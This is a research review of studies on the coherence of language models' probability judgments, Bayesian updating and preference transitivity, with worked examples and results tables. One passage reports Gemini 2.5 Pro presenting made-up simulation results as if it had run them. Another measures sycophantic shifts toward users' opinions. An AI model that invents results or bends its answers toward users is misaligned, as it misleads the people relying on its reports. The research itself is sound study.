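In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) found only small contradictions among each of two recent models' answers, even though each question was asked in a separate conversation. In one problem, a newspaper reports that a textile plant won't close, and the model has to judge from track records whether the paper is careful. The correct probability that it is careful is 25.8%. The plant's chance of closing is 11.4% if the paper is careful and 37.4% if it is careless, so the overall chance should be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 30.7%. Potash asked for each number and compared the model's direct answer with the one its other answers implied.

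The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5, and larger for five other models. On the hardest problems, which had several linked claims and described the evidence only in words, the average gaps for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 were equivalent to about 15 and 19 points for a probability near 50%. Longer reasoning didn't seem to help, since the two most coherent models reasoned the least.

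Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate noise from lasting contradictions. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but most of GLM's came from answers that varied with the wording, so averaging several runs should reduce it. Gemini's contradictions mostly persisted across wordings. Within every model, the answers with the largest gaps were also the least accurate, so a user can treat a contradiction as a warning before the truth is known.

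These results don't refute those of Filbry and colleagues. Potash's prompts contained all the evidence, so separate conversations could reach the same answer by the same calculation, whereas a question about Taiwan leaves the model to decide which facts matter and how much. Potash's models were also newer. Testing GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on the ForecastBench scenarios would show which difference matters more.

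### Who is the agent?

Goldstein accepts that the argument is much weaker within a single conversation, and distinguishes the agent of the model from the agent of the context. On the second view, each conversation creates its own agent, whose opinions form with its first few answers. The two Taiwan answers would then come from two agents who disagree, as two human forecasters might, and neither agent would be irrational.

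Two conversations with the same model are only partly comparable to two human forecasters, who usually disagree because they know different things or weigh them differently. The conversations start with the same knowledge, so a difference of 23 points between them reflects only the wording and chance.

For practical purposes, whether to treat a single conversation or the whole system as one agent depends on how people use the model. If a company uses it to price thousands of related contracts in separate conversations, a trader can buy from one and sell to another when their prices differ, so consistency across conversations matters. Consistency within a conversation matters more to an analyst who works through a problem in one long conversation. Filbry and colleagues suggest giving AI systems for scientific research an explicit record of their beliefs that carries over between conversations.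 A company that did this could reasonably treat the whole system as one agent.

### Is there a crossing date?

No expert panel appears to have taken these checks. Paleka and colleagues deliberately left out human forecasts. Zhu and Griffiths compared their models with people from an earlier psychology experiment and found the same pattern of errors, but they don't describe those people as experts.

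In the closest expert result, a survey by Arkes and colleagues, 78% of specialist physicians failed a conjunction test. The physicians answered everything in one sitting, so the fairest comparison is with models in a single conversation, where Gemini failed in 10% of scenarios and Gemma in about 3%. This suggests that models are already more consistent than busy experts answering quickly, although the questions and scoring were different.

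We can't estimate when models will overtake experts without human and model scores on the same test. Even the trend for models alone is unclear, because Fluri and colleagues counted only gaps above 20 points for negations, Paleka and colleagues counted gaps of about 10 points near the middle of the scale, and Filbry and colleagues counted every gap. Within one conversation, the best models have little room left to improve and could at most tie with a careful expert. For a fair comparison across conversations, researchers would have to ask experts the related questions weeks apart, so that they forgot their earlier answers.

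## Do models revise beliefs as Bayes' rule requires?

A model's probabilities can agree with one another today and still change by the wrong amount when new evidence comes in. Bayes' rule gives the right amount, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

Odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a mechanic thinks there is a 20% chance that a pump has a worn bearing, or odds of 1 to 4. The pump then makes a grinding noise, which is six times as likely with a worn bearing as with a good one. Multiplying the odds by six gives 6 to 4, a probability of 60%.

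Researchers often take logarithms, which turns the multiplication into addition. The log odds start at −1.4, the noise adds ln 6 = 1.8, and the result is 0.4. This scale makes it easy to measure how far an update falls short. A mechanic who added only 40% of the right amount would reach 34% instead of 60%.

### Whose numbers?

To score an update, the tester needs a correct answer to compare it with. One option is to calculate that answer from the model's own probabilities. The tester asks how likely a worn bearing is, how likely a grinding noise would be with and without one, and how likely a worn bearing is given the noise. The tester then uses Bayes' rule to check whether the last answer follows from the others. This tests only whether the model's answers are consistent with each other, so a model that wrongly took grinding as a sign of a healthy pump would pass if it lowered its probability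 of a worn bearing accordingly.

The other option is to put all the numbers in the prompt, so that there is a single correct posterior (the probability after seeing the evidence). This tests whether the model can find that answer, and a model can fail through bad arithmetic alone. But it doesn't test whether the model can judge for itself how strong a piece of evidence is, which is most of what a mechanic or a doctor has to do.

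### Do larger models update better?

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov et al., 2025) tested the self-consistency of base models using their token probabilities. In one example, the text mentions a discussion of literature and continues "My favourite author is". The researchers measured the probabilities the model gave to "Jane Austen" and "William Shakespeare" as the next words. They then inserted a sentence about preferring social observers and measured the probabilities again. Finally, they put the author first and measured the probability that the sentence about social observers would follow.

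If that sentence is five times as probable after Austen as after Shakespeare, seeing it should multiply the odds of Austen against Shakespeare by five. Imran and colleagues made 6,460 such comparisons in ten categories and calculated the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient:

BCC = correlation between the log likelihood ratio (the expected update) and the change in log odds (the observed update)

A BCC of 1 means the observed updates are perfectly proportional to the expected ones, and 0 means they are unrelated. A correlation ignores the size of the updates, so the slope of observed against expected updates also matters, and it should be 1. The table compares a smaller and a larger model from each family.

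| Family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Slope | Updates in the expected direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 0.14 → 1.6 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.35 → 0.33 | 64% → 68% |
| Pythia | 0.2 → 12.0 | 0.51 → 0.68 | 0.34 → 0.40 | 64% → 74% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.7 → 10.3 | 0.59 → 0.69 | 0.30 → 0.35 | 70% → 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 → 8.0 | 0.66 → 0.74 | 0.38 → 0.46 | 74% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.1 → 14.8 | 0.67 → 0.74 | 0.39 → 0.48 | 74% → 76% |

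Across all the models, the BCC correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model). But even the largest model had fewer than 15 billion parameters, and all of them revised their beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires. A slope of 0.4 corresponds to the mechanic who stops at 34%.

The low slopes may partly come from how the researchers measured the updates. The slope was lower when the evidence sentences were less probable. The probability of an unusual sentence depends on its wording as well as its meaning, which can add random noise to the expected updates. That noise flattens the slope even if the model's updates are right.

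The improvement with model size seems to conflict with Fluri and colleagues' 2023 finding that GPT-4 was hardly more consistent with Bayes' rule than GPT-3.5. They blamed the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A", since Bayes' rule links probabilities in both directions. Imran and colleagues reply that the reversal curse should have spoiled their own results too. They suggest that Fluri and colleagues' measure, based on the size of the errors, may penalize confident models.

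For example, a model that answers 50% to every question has no error, because Bayes' rule also gives 50% when the prior is 50% and the evidence is equally likely either way. A more confident model might give a hypothesis a 10% chance and rate the evidence as 20 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule then requires it to move to 69%. If it answers 50%, its error is 19 points, even though it moved 40 points in the right direction.

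*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) also used an error-based measure and found little effect of size. The root-mean-square error was 0.307 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 0.454 for a Mistral model with 7 billion, 0.257 for Phi-4 with 14 billion and 0.269 for the commercial model Claude Haiku 4.5. This fits the explanation, but these were chat models that stated their probabilities in words, which could also account for the difference. Researchers could test this by calculating both measures for the same models.

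### Twenty questions and invented proteins

In October 2026, Filbry and colleagues tested how models update their beliefs. They used a game of twenty questions to test self-consistency and a simulated laboratory, ProteinWorld, to test whether models could recover a fixed posterior. They ran each test 40 times.

In the game, the model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. The researchers asked it how probable each answer would be for each candidate animal, then multiplied each candidate's probabilities together. Suppose three answers each have a probability of 0.9 for an otter, but probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for a cat. The products are 0.729 for the otter and 0.045 for the cat. If these were the only candidates and were equally likely at the start, the model should give the otter a probability of 94%.

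ProteinWorld has eight kinds of protein with made-up names and properties, so a model can't have learned about them in training. The prompt gives the starting probabilities and describes how each property varies within each kind of protein. The model then chooses experiments and updates its probabilities after each result.

Five open models did badly on both tasks when run without reasoning mode. On average, their final probability for the right answer was at least 30 percentage points lower than that of an ideal Bayesian updater that chose its own experiments. In a small example with four equally likely proteins, one measurement was about 29 times as probable for Xylocorein as for Nebulase, and it practically ruled out the other two. Xylocorein's probability should therefore have risen to 96.7%. Gemma 4 31B assigned it 64.3%, moving the log odds between the two proteins by only about a sixth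 of the right amount.

With reasoning mode on, the same model answered 96.7%. All three models that Filbry and colleagues tested in this mode came close to the exact answers in the simple version of ProteinWorld, however many experiments they were given. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or answers cut off before the calculation was finished. The models also needlessly rechecked correct results for thousands of tokens. In the game of twenty questions, Gemma's updates stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

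In a harder version, the properties depend on one another in such a way that no formula gives the answer. The practical solution is a Monte Carlo simulation, which averages the results of many random cases. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers after two experiments in another four-protein example.

| Protein | Reasoning only | Told not to simulate | Reasoning and code | Ideal updater |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
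| Chronocortin | 10.2% | 54.6% | 37.2% | 36.0% |
| Glycorectin | 0.8% | 45.4% | 21.4% | 21.6% |
| Luminase | 4.3% | 0.0% | 14.8% | 16.2% |
| Somatoplexin | 84.7% | 0.0% | 26.6% | 26.1% |

Using reasoning alone, Gemini set up the problem correctly and identified the need for a simulation. It could not run one, but it reported made-up results as if it had. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it reasoned from average values and ruled out two proteins that together had a 42% chance of being right. Such a mistake is hard to undo, because odds of zero stay at zero whatever the later evidence.

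When Gemini could run code, it wrote a correct simulation with a million random cases per protein. Across the harder runs, its updates and its success at finding the right protein closely matched the ideal updater's. Filbry and colleagues tried code only with Gemini, a 2025 model, so newer models may well match or exceed it. The model could set up the problem correctly all along and lacked only a way to do the calculation, which a statistician would also need a computer to do.

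### The martingale test

Someone who follows Bayes' rule can't expect new evidence to raise or lower their probability on average. Suppose a doctor gives a disease a 30% chance and orders a test that is equally likely to come back positive or negative. If a positive result would raise the probability to 50%, a negative one has to lower it to 10%, because the average must still be 30%. If the doctor planned to move to 50% after a positive result and 20% after a negative one, the average would be 35%, and the doctor should already give the disease a 35% chance.

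Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used the property to build a test that doesn't require asking a model for likelihoods. In their example, a drug trial has results for 50 of its 100 patients. A language model predicts the next patient's result, then makes up results for further patients and predicts again. The made-up results contain no new information, so the prediction shouldn't change on average.

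In the experiments, models such as Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 continued simple random sequences. Given 50 observations that each had one of two values, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian updater when they generated 25 more. GPT-4 was the main exception. Deviations were more frequent when the models generated 100 more. In the main test with numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated.

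The failures on long sequences are weaker evidence than those on short ones. A model with a 1% chance of going off track at each step will do so in 22% of 25-step sequences and 63% of 100-step sequences. Falck and colleagues make a similar point, and limited the length of their sequences for this reason. They also found that the largest GPT-3 model, a base model, did better on the two-value sequences than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They suspect that post-training, which also made GPT-4's calibration worse, caused the difference.

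A Bayesian updater should also give the same prediction whatever order the trial's patients appear in. But language models' predictions depend on the order of the examples in the prompt, according to the review *Everything Is Prediction*.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the martingale test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same question repeatedly with its previous answers in the prompt. Its probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then stabilized. The drift was much smaller when the prompt started with five answers that the model had given independently, and fine-tuning also reduced it. But the probabilities would also stabilize if the model merely copied the mix of its earlier answers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

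A model can also fail this kind of test without misreporting its beliefs. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), which develops a related check, notes that a decision-maker can sincerely hold inconsistent beliefs.

### When the evidence is the user's opinion

Language models often agree too readily with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Sycophancy is hard to measure because a user's opinion can be evidence. If a user says "I believe this negotiation will fail", a model that then gives failure a higher probability may be updating sensibly.

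Atwell and colleagues separated the two by attributing the same opinion either to a named third person or to the user. They treated any extra shift toward the user's opinion as sycophancy. The models predicted how conversations would end and judged whether actions were moral and whether behavior was acceptable in a given country.

All the models moved further toward the user. The extra shift in log odds was 0.62 for Llama 3.2 3B, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 65%. For GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 it was about 0.07, which would move a probability of 50% by less than two percentage points. Some of the extra shift could be reasonable if the model treats users as better informed about the case than strangers.

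Whether sycophancy makes a model less Bayesian depends on its other errors. The user's agreement pushed a model further from the right answer when it had already moved too far toward an outcome, but happened to bring it closer when it hadn't moved far enough. Claude Haiku 4.5's error therefore rose in some cases and fell in others, and the average hardly changed.

Atwell and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on the 600 of its own answers that best followed Bayes' rule. The model mostly learned to give other people's opinions nearly as much weight as the user's. The extra shift toward the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift toward a third person's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66, so the total effect of a user's opinion fell only from 1.16 to 0.78.

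In *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (2026), Linlu Qiu and colleagues trained models to imitate the predictions of an ideal Bayesian updater. An ideal updater is often wrong at first because it has seen little evidence, but its predictions show how far each new piece of evidence should move a belief. According to Atwell and colleagues' summary of the results, models deviated from Bayesian updating more than people did before this training, and its benefits seemed to carry over to other tasks. Developers may therefore be able to train models to update better without waiting for larger ones.

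### Models and clinicians

In October 2023, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-4 the five cases from Morgan and colleagues' survey of practitioners and ran each case 100 times (*Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*). The table shows the median probability of disease before a test and after a positive result.

| Case | Reference answer | GPT-4 | Practitioners |
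| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumonia | 25–42% → 46–65% | 72% → 95% | 80% → 95% |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% → 3–9% | 1% → 8% | 5% → 50% |
| Heart disease | 1–4% → 2–11% | 3% → 69% | 10% → 70% |
| Bacteria in urine, no symptoms | 0–1% → 0–8% | 26% → 90% | 20% → 80% |
| Textbook problem | given → 2% | 2% | 95% |

GPT-4's average error was smaller than the practitioners' both before the test and after a negative result. After a positive result, it did better in two cases, about equally well in two and worse in one. Part of its advantage came from giving more consistent answers. In the urine case, its median estimate before the test was further from the truth than the practitioners', but its average error was smaller because the practitioners' answers varied so much.

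GPT-4 was better at judging how common diseases are than at judging what a test result means. For heart disease, its estimate before the test result was in the right range, but its median answers imply that it then multiplied the odds by about 72. The reference answers imply a multiplier of only about 2 to 3, and the practitioners' was 21. For breast cancer, GPT-4's initial estimate was too high, but it then multiplied the odds by less than 9, when the reference answers imply at least 15. These two errors offset each other, so its final estimate was in the right range.

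The urine case described a patient with only harmless bacteria as having a urinary tract infection. Some practitioners noticed the error, but GPT-4 apparently accepted the diagnosis. A model that applies Bayes' rule correctly can still be badly wrong if it accepts a false premise.

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, gave the same five cases to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did about as well as GPT-4, except on the heart test, where it came closer to the right range. It improved much more on other medical tasks. On questions about managing patients, its median score was 86%, compared with 42% for GPT-4 and 34% for physicians using conventional resources. In emergency-room cases, the related model o1 gave the right diagnosis or a very close one at the first assessment 66% of the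 time, compared with 54% and 48% for two attending physicians.

So "superhuman" describes these models' diagnoses better than their probability estimates. The published version appeared in Science in 2026, and EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning* cites it under a title that no longer includes the word.

No one seems to have repeated the probability comparison with a newer model. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 written cases. The models were consistently weakest at differential diagnosis (listing the conditions a patient might have) and stronger at naming the final diagnosis. This suggests they still have trouble when several explanations remain possible, but it doesn't show how well they weigh test results.

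### Explicit problems and long conversations

Models had passed most experts on textbook Bayes problems by the end of 2023. GPT-4 gave the right answer to Rodman and colleagues' textbook problem almost every time, while the median practitioner was off by 93 percentage points. The problem is famous and dates from 1978, so GPT-4 may have seen it in training, but that can't explain the 2026 results on invented proteins. Even superforecasters solved only about half of the problems Mellers and colleagues gave them. As with consistency checks, though, a model can at most match a careful expert.

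In long pieces of work, evidence usually arrives a little at a time, and nobody states how strong it is. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) tested seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters under conditions closer to these. In the simplest task, a model sees 100 flips of a biased coin one by one and predicts the next flip each time. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads is (1 + heads so far) / (2 + flips so far). After 15 heads in 20 flips, it is 16/22, or 73%.

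Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often went too far toward 0% or 100%. The larger models' error may partly be an artifact of how Samanta and colleagues measured belief. They asked for a prediction and used the token probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the model's belief. The best single prediction for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time is always heads, so a model that gives "heads" a probability near 100% may just be choosing the best answer.

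The results on the other tasks are harder to explain away. In one, a model sees a user's ratings of 50 films, works out which of four types of viewer the user is, and predicts the user's rating of another film. Larger models were better at identifying the type, but this didn't reliably make their predictions more accurate. In another, the model judges how urgently patients need care when some exaggerate their symptoms and others play them down. The models did worse when they talked with the patient than when they only read the same information. When they judged personal conflicts, talking with one of the people involved biased them toward that person.

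These models come from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, and they gave their probabilities without reasoning first. Reasoning made a large difference in Filbry and colleagues' experiments, so current models would probably do better. The coin task is based on a 1960s experiment in which people watched chips being drawn from one of two bags and estimated which bag they came from. Experts could take a very similar test, but BayesBench includes no human scores.

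## Are models' preferences transitive?

Recent models rarely choose A over B, B over C, and then C over A when the options are very different. On closely matched options and moral questions, their choices often depend on which option comes first, and many models don't follow a single stable ranking.

### From pairs of options to a scale

To test transitivity, a researcher shows a model two options, labeled A and B, and asks which it prefers. A list of 500 options has 124,750 pairs, so researchers usually ask about a sample of them. They then use the answers to score each option on a scale of how strongly the model prefers it.

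In Thurstone's model, an option's value varies from one choice to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the averages into a probability. If a kayak's average is 0.8 points above a horse's, and the two variances sum to 1, the model should choose the kayak 79% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model uses a logistic curve instead, so the gap between two options' numbers is the log odds of choosing one over the other. A good scale also predicts choices that the researcher didn't use to fit it.

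Researchers also count cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Three options form three pairs, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sets of answers. Six give a ranking, and the other two are the cycle above and its reverse. Someone who flipped a coin for each pair would therefore produce a cycle 25% of the time.

Even a chooser with a fixed ranking produces some cycles by mistake. If they pick A over B with probability p, B over C with probability q, and C over A with probability r, the chance of a cycle is pqr + (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − r). Suppose the ranking is A, B, C and the error rate is 5% on each pair. Then p and q are 0.95, r is 0.05, and the chance of a cycle is 4.75%. So when newer models produce fewer cycles, their answers may simply have become less random.

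A preference for one position can also distort the count of cycles. A model that always picks the first option produces a cycle if the questions are "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?", but a consistent ranking if the last question is "A or C?". Researchers therefore often ask each question in both orders and average the answers. A model that always picks the first option then chooses each option in a pair 50% of the time and looks indifferent between them.

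### Utility Engineering

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. More capable models, as measured by MMLU exam questions, had more transitive preferences. Among the largest models, less than 1% of triplets were cycles. More capable models also chose more decisively and more consistently when the order of the two options was swapped. The researchers treat this as a sign of completeness, meaning that a model has a preference between any two options. A Thurstone scale also predicted more capable models' choices better.

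The 1% figure is far below the 25% that random choices would produce, but the test was fairly easy. Three outcomes drawn at random from such a varied list will often differ greatly in value, and even a model with only rough preferences can consistently rank a kayak, a fall in poverty and an asteroid strike.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models value a gamble at the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their odds, as expected utility theory requires. If a kayak is worth 2 points and a horse 0, a 50–50 gamble between them should be worth 1. The average error shrank as models became more capable, including when they had to judge the odds themselves. For example, a Democratic win in the 2028 presidential election should be worth the average over the possible candidates, weighted by their chances.

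In another test, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models increasingly use their utilities to make decisions. But the fitted utilities failed to predict a large minority of the answers, and even correct predictions don't show that the models use these utilities to decide.

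They also argue that position bias expresses indifference. GPT-4o picked whichever option came first when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it always took $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Across many models, averaging the results from the two orders made the scale better at predicting other choices, which supports this reading.

But indifference over a wide range is a problem for a utility scale. If GPT-4o were also indifferent between the car and $4,000, the car would need the same utility as both $3,000 and $4,000. That is impossible if the model prefers $4,000 to $3,000. Thurstone's model can only approximate such choices by treating them as noise.

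### Small improvements

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models' preferences remain consistent when an option gets slightly better or worse. They took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. For instance, a new right to protest could be weakened by requiring a police permit or strengthened by protecting protesters from losing their jobs. The final set had 100 seven-statement sequences, each running from weakest to strongest.

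The models compared every version with 30 other statements. If a model prefers the right to protest over a new park, it should prefer a stronger version of that right over the park too. If that model instead preferred the park over the stronger right, but the stronger right over the basic one, its preferences would be cyclic. When models directly compared two versions from the same ladder, they agreed with the intended order 97.3% of the time on average, so they could generally tell which version was better.

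For each ladder and comparison statement, Ajayi and colleagues calculated how often the model chose each of the seven versions. In 59.5% of cases on average, this share never dropped from one step to the next. This is much less impressive than a cycle rate below 1%, but the test is much stricter. A ladder fails if there is a single drop anywhere on it, even from 95% to 90%, where the model still prefers both versions to the comparison statement and there is no cycle. If drops were independent, about 92% of individual steps would have to pass for 60% of ladders to pass.

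The table shows the six models tested both with and without reasoning mode. The last two columns give the share of cases in which a statistical test found a trend along the ladder.

| Model | No drops, reasoning off | No drops, reasoning on | Trend, reasoning off | Trend, reasoning on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
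| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |

Reasoning reduced the number of ladders with drops for every model except GLM-4.5, and the improvement was largest in the GPT-5.4 family. But trends became rarer for all six models. If a model always chooses all seven versions, or never chooses any, the share never drops and there is no trend. Some of the improvement may come from more one-sided answers rather than greater sensitivity to how good each version is.

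More capable models didn't do better on this test. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the larger GPT-5.4 in both modes, and the old and small Llama 3.1 8B, at 60.0%, did slightly better than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Results also varied by topic, averaging 89% with reasoning on for statements about life and species but 39% for those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues argue that random noise would affect all topics equally, but noise changes more answers when the options are close in value, which may be more common in disputes about freedom.

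### When models have to do the task they choose

In all of these tests, the model's choice has no consequences. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) put models in a game where earning the maximum number of points brought a penalty, such as being shut down. They found few unified preferences. A model that weighs points and shutdown on one scale should trade them off consistently, but the game was artificial, and models may not have treated the threat as real.

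Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, used ordinary tasks instead. Twenty models chose one of two tasks and then had to do it. One set of tasks had 200 questions, mostly real ones from Quora. The other had 180 tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. To save money, the researchers stopped the models after 300 tokens on the GDPval tasks, without telling them in advance.

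On the Quora questions, more capable models produced fewer cycles (r = −0.67), as did newer models (r = −0.69). Unlike Mazeika and colleagues, Wang and colleagues counted cycles from individual choices without averaging over the two orders, so a model with a strong position bias could produce cycles even if it had a stable ranking of the tasks.

Some of the position biases were very large. When two GDPval tasks were equally attractive, Llama 3.3 70B's odds of picking the first were 257 to 1. Reasoning models were much less biased. Their average bias on GDPval tasks corresponds to odds of about 1.8 to 1 in favor of one position, compared with 11 to 1 for models without reasoning.

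When Wang and colleagues removed the six most biased models from the Quora analysis, the correlation weakened to −0.60. It was still statistically significant, but the rank correlation was not (−0.43, p = 0.13). On the GDPval tasks, the same filter left only 13 models, and the correlation was not significant (−0.25, p = 0.42). The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of that size with 13 models runs from about −0.70 to 0.35, so the real trend could be strong or absent.

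Wang and colleagues consider the unfiltered results more representative, because cyclic choices are incoherent whatever causes them. That makes sense if the question is whether a trader could exploit the model. The filtered results are more informative about whether models increasingly have a stable ranking of tasks, and on professional work they provide little evidence of a trend. The study has no human scores, so it can't show whether models are more or less transitive than people.

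### Gambles and portfolios

Transitivity is one of the four axioms of expected utility theory. The others are:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options, though it may be indifferent.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a 50% chance of A to a 50% chance of B when the other half of the gamble is the same.

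An agent satisfies all four exactly when its choices maximize the expected value of some utility function.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested models on all four axioms in *Sparks of Rationality*. Reasoning mode consistently improved compliance across model families and sizes. Models without reasoning often failed even basic requirements, and the researchers consider such models unsuitable for economic decisions.

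Some tasks specified a clear goal, and a model can pass the ones involving gambles for money by doing arithmetic. The researchers studied Qwen3 4B, a small open model, in more detail. With reasoning on, it almost always took a gamble if the expected payout was higher than the guaranteed sum and refused it otherwise. An agent that always follows this rule satisfies all four axioms, so high compliance on such gambles may show only that the model can calculate expected payouts, which wouldn't help it choose between two jobs.

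Qwen3 was less consistent with the theory when the odds were unknown. It strongly preferred a gamble with a known 50% chance of winning to one with unknown odds. After Tak and colleagues prompted it to feel mild fear, it never gambled. Refusing every gamble is transitive, but the change shows how far a short instruction can shift a model's preferences.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested 12 models without reasoning on choices between portfolios with different expected returns and risks. After correcting for position, it scored transitivity on triplets where the first two choices formed a chain, such as A over B and B over C. Picking at random would make the third choice consistent with the first two half the time. Claude 4.5 Haiku's third choice was consistent 85.7% of the time, and the other models' between 95.7% and 100%.

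The same models failed simpler checks. When the two portfolios were identical, GPT-4o put more than 99% of its probability on one label. Buchanan and Foster point out that this does no harm, because both choices lead to the same portfolio. The result also fits Mazeika and colleagues' view that position bias expresses indifference.

A bigger concern is that adding a third portfolio, clearly worse than the other two, changed the odds of the models choosing one of those two over the other. GPT-4o's average score on this check corresponds to a more than fivefold change in those odds. How strongly the models preferred one portfolio to another therefore depended on the other options available. Counting preference cycles would not detect this, because the models still ranked the portfolios consistently.

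### Moral values

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested five models without reasoning between January and April 2026 on violations of seven moral principles, including fairness, loyalty and care for people's physical well-being. The researchers gave each model two short descriptions, asked which was morally worse, and took the probability of each answer from the token probabilities. They presented each pair in both orders at six levels of severity, which gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each model.

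In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more likely answers fit a single ranking of the seven principles. In only 8 of those 36, the model gave every one of those answers at least 90% probability. This is far better than chance, though Wasson and colleagues regard it as weak and unstable structure. Random answers would fit a ranking only 0.24% of the time, because only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible combinations of 21 answers match one.

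Only 13 of the 60 sets passed the mixture test, which allows a chooser's ranking to vary. Wasson and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's moral judgments were transitive under suitable models. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because researchers have to estimate people's choice probabilities from repeated answers and allow for sampling error, while here even a tiny violation counted against the AI model.

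The effect of order is harder to justify. Swapping the two descriptions changed the model's ranking or its violations of transitivity in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, it almost completely reversed Grok's ranking of the seven principles. GPT-5.2 was the most stable, but its results stayed the same in only three of six cases.

Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets. Four of the five models then had a transitive ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last, much like most people. For three of them, the averaged ranking didn't match any of the 12 individual sets. A small example shows how this can happen:

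| Probability of choosing | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B over C | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| A over C | 30% | 90% | 60% |

Each set contains a cycle, but the averages give a consistent ranking of A, B, C. Any study that averages before testing for transitivity can miss such cycles, including Utility Engineering, which averages over the two orders in which the options are presented. Averaging over the orders is reasonable if a model that changes its answer with the order is indifferent between the options. But Wasson and colleagues found that the order often changed the whole ranking. Models with reasoning might do better, since they show much less position bias on other tasks.

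### Budgets

Economists have a test of preferences that doesn't require asking about every pair. A shopper has $10 to spend on apples and loaves of bread, and the prices change between two trips:

| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Shopper buys | Cost of the other trip's basket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First trip | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 loaves | $8 |
| Second trip | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 loaves | $8 |

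On each trip, the shopper could have bought the other basket and had $2 left. Their first choice suggests that they prefer the basket with more bread, and their second that they prefer the one with more apples. No utility function in which more is better fits both choices.

The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, forbids such contradictions. Suppose someone's choices show, directly or through a chain of other choices, that they like basket X at least as much as basket Y. Then whenever they choose Y, X must cost at least their whole budget. By Afriat's theorem, choices obey GARP exactly when some utility function accounts for them.

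The Critical Cost Efficiency Index, or CCEI, measures how serious the violations are. It is the largest share of each budget that the tester can count as available without finding a contradiction, so consistent choices score 1. In the example, the contradiction disappears once the tester counts less than $8 of each $10, because the other basket then costs more than the counted amount. The CCEI is therefore 0.8.

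In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budget problems about risk, time, social preferences and food. According to Andrews, its average CCEI was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than human subjects scored in comparable experiments. Choi and colleagues tested a large sample of Dutch adults, who averaged 0.88 on the same index. So a model that is now several generations old beat ordinary people on this measure, but no experts took the test.

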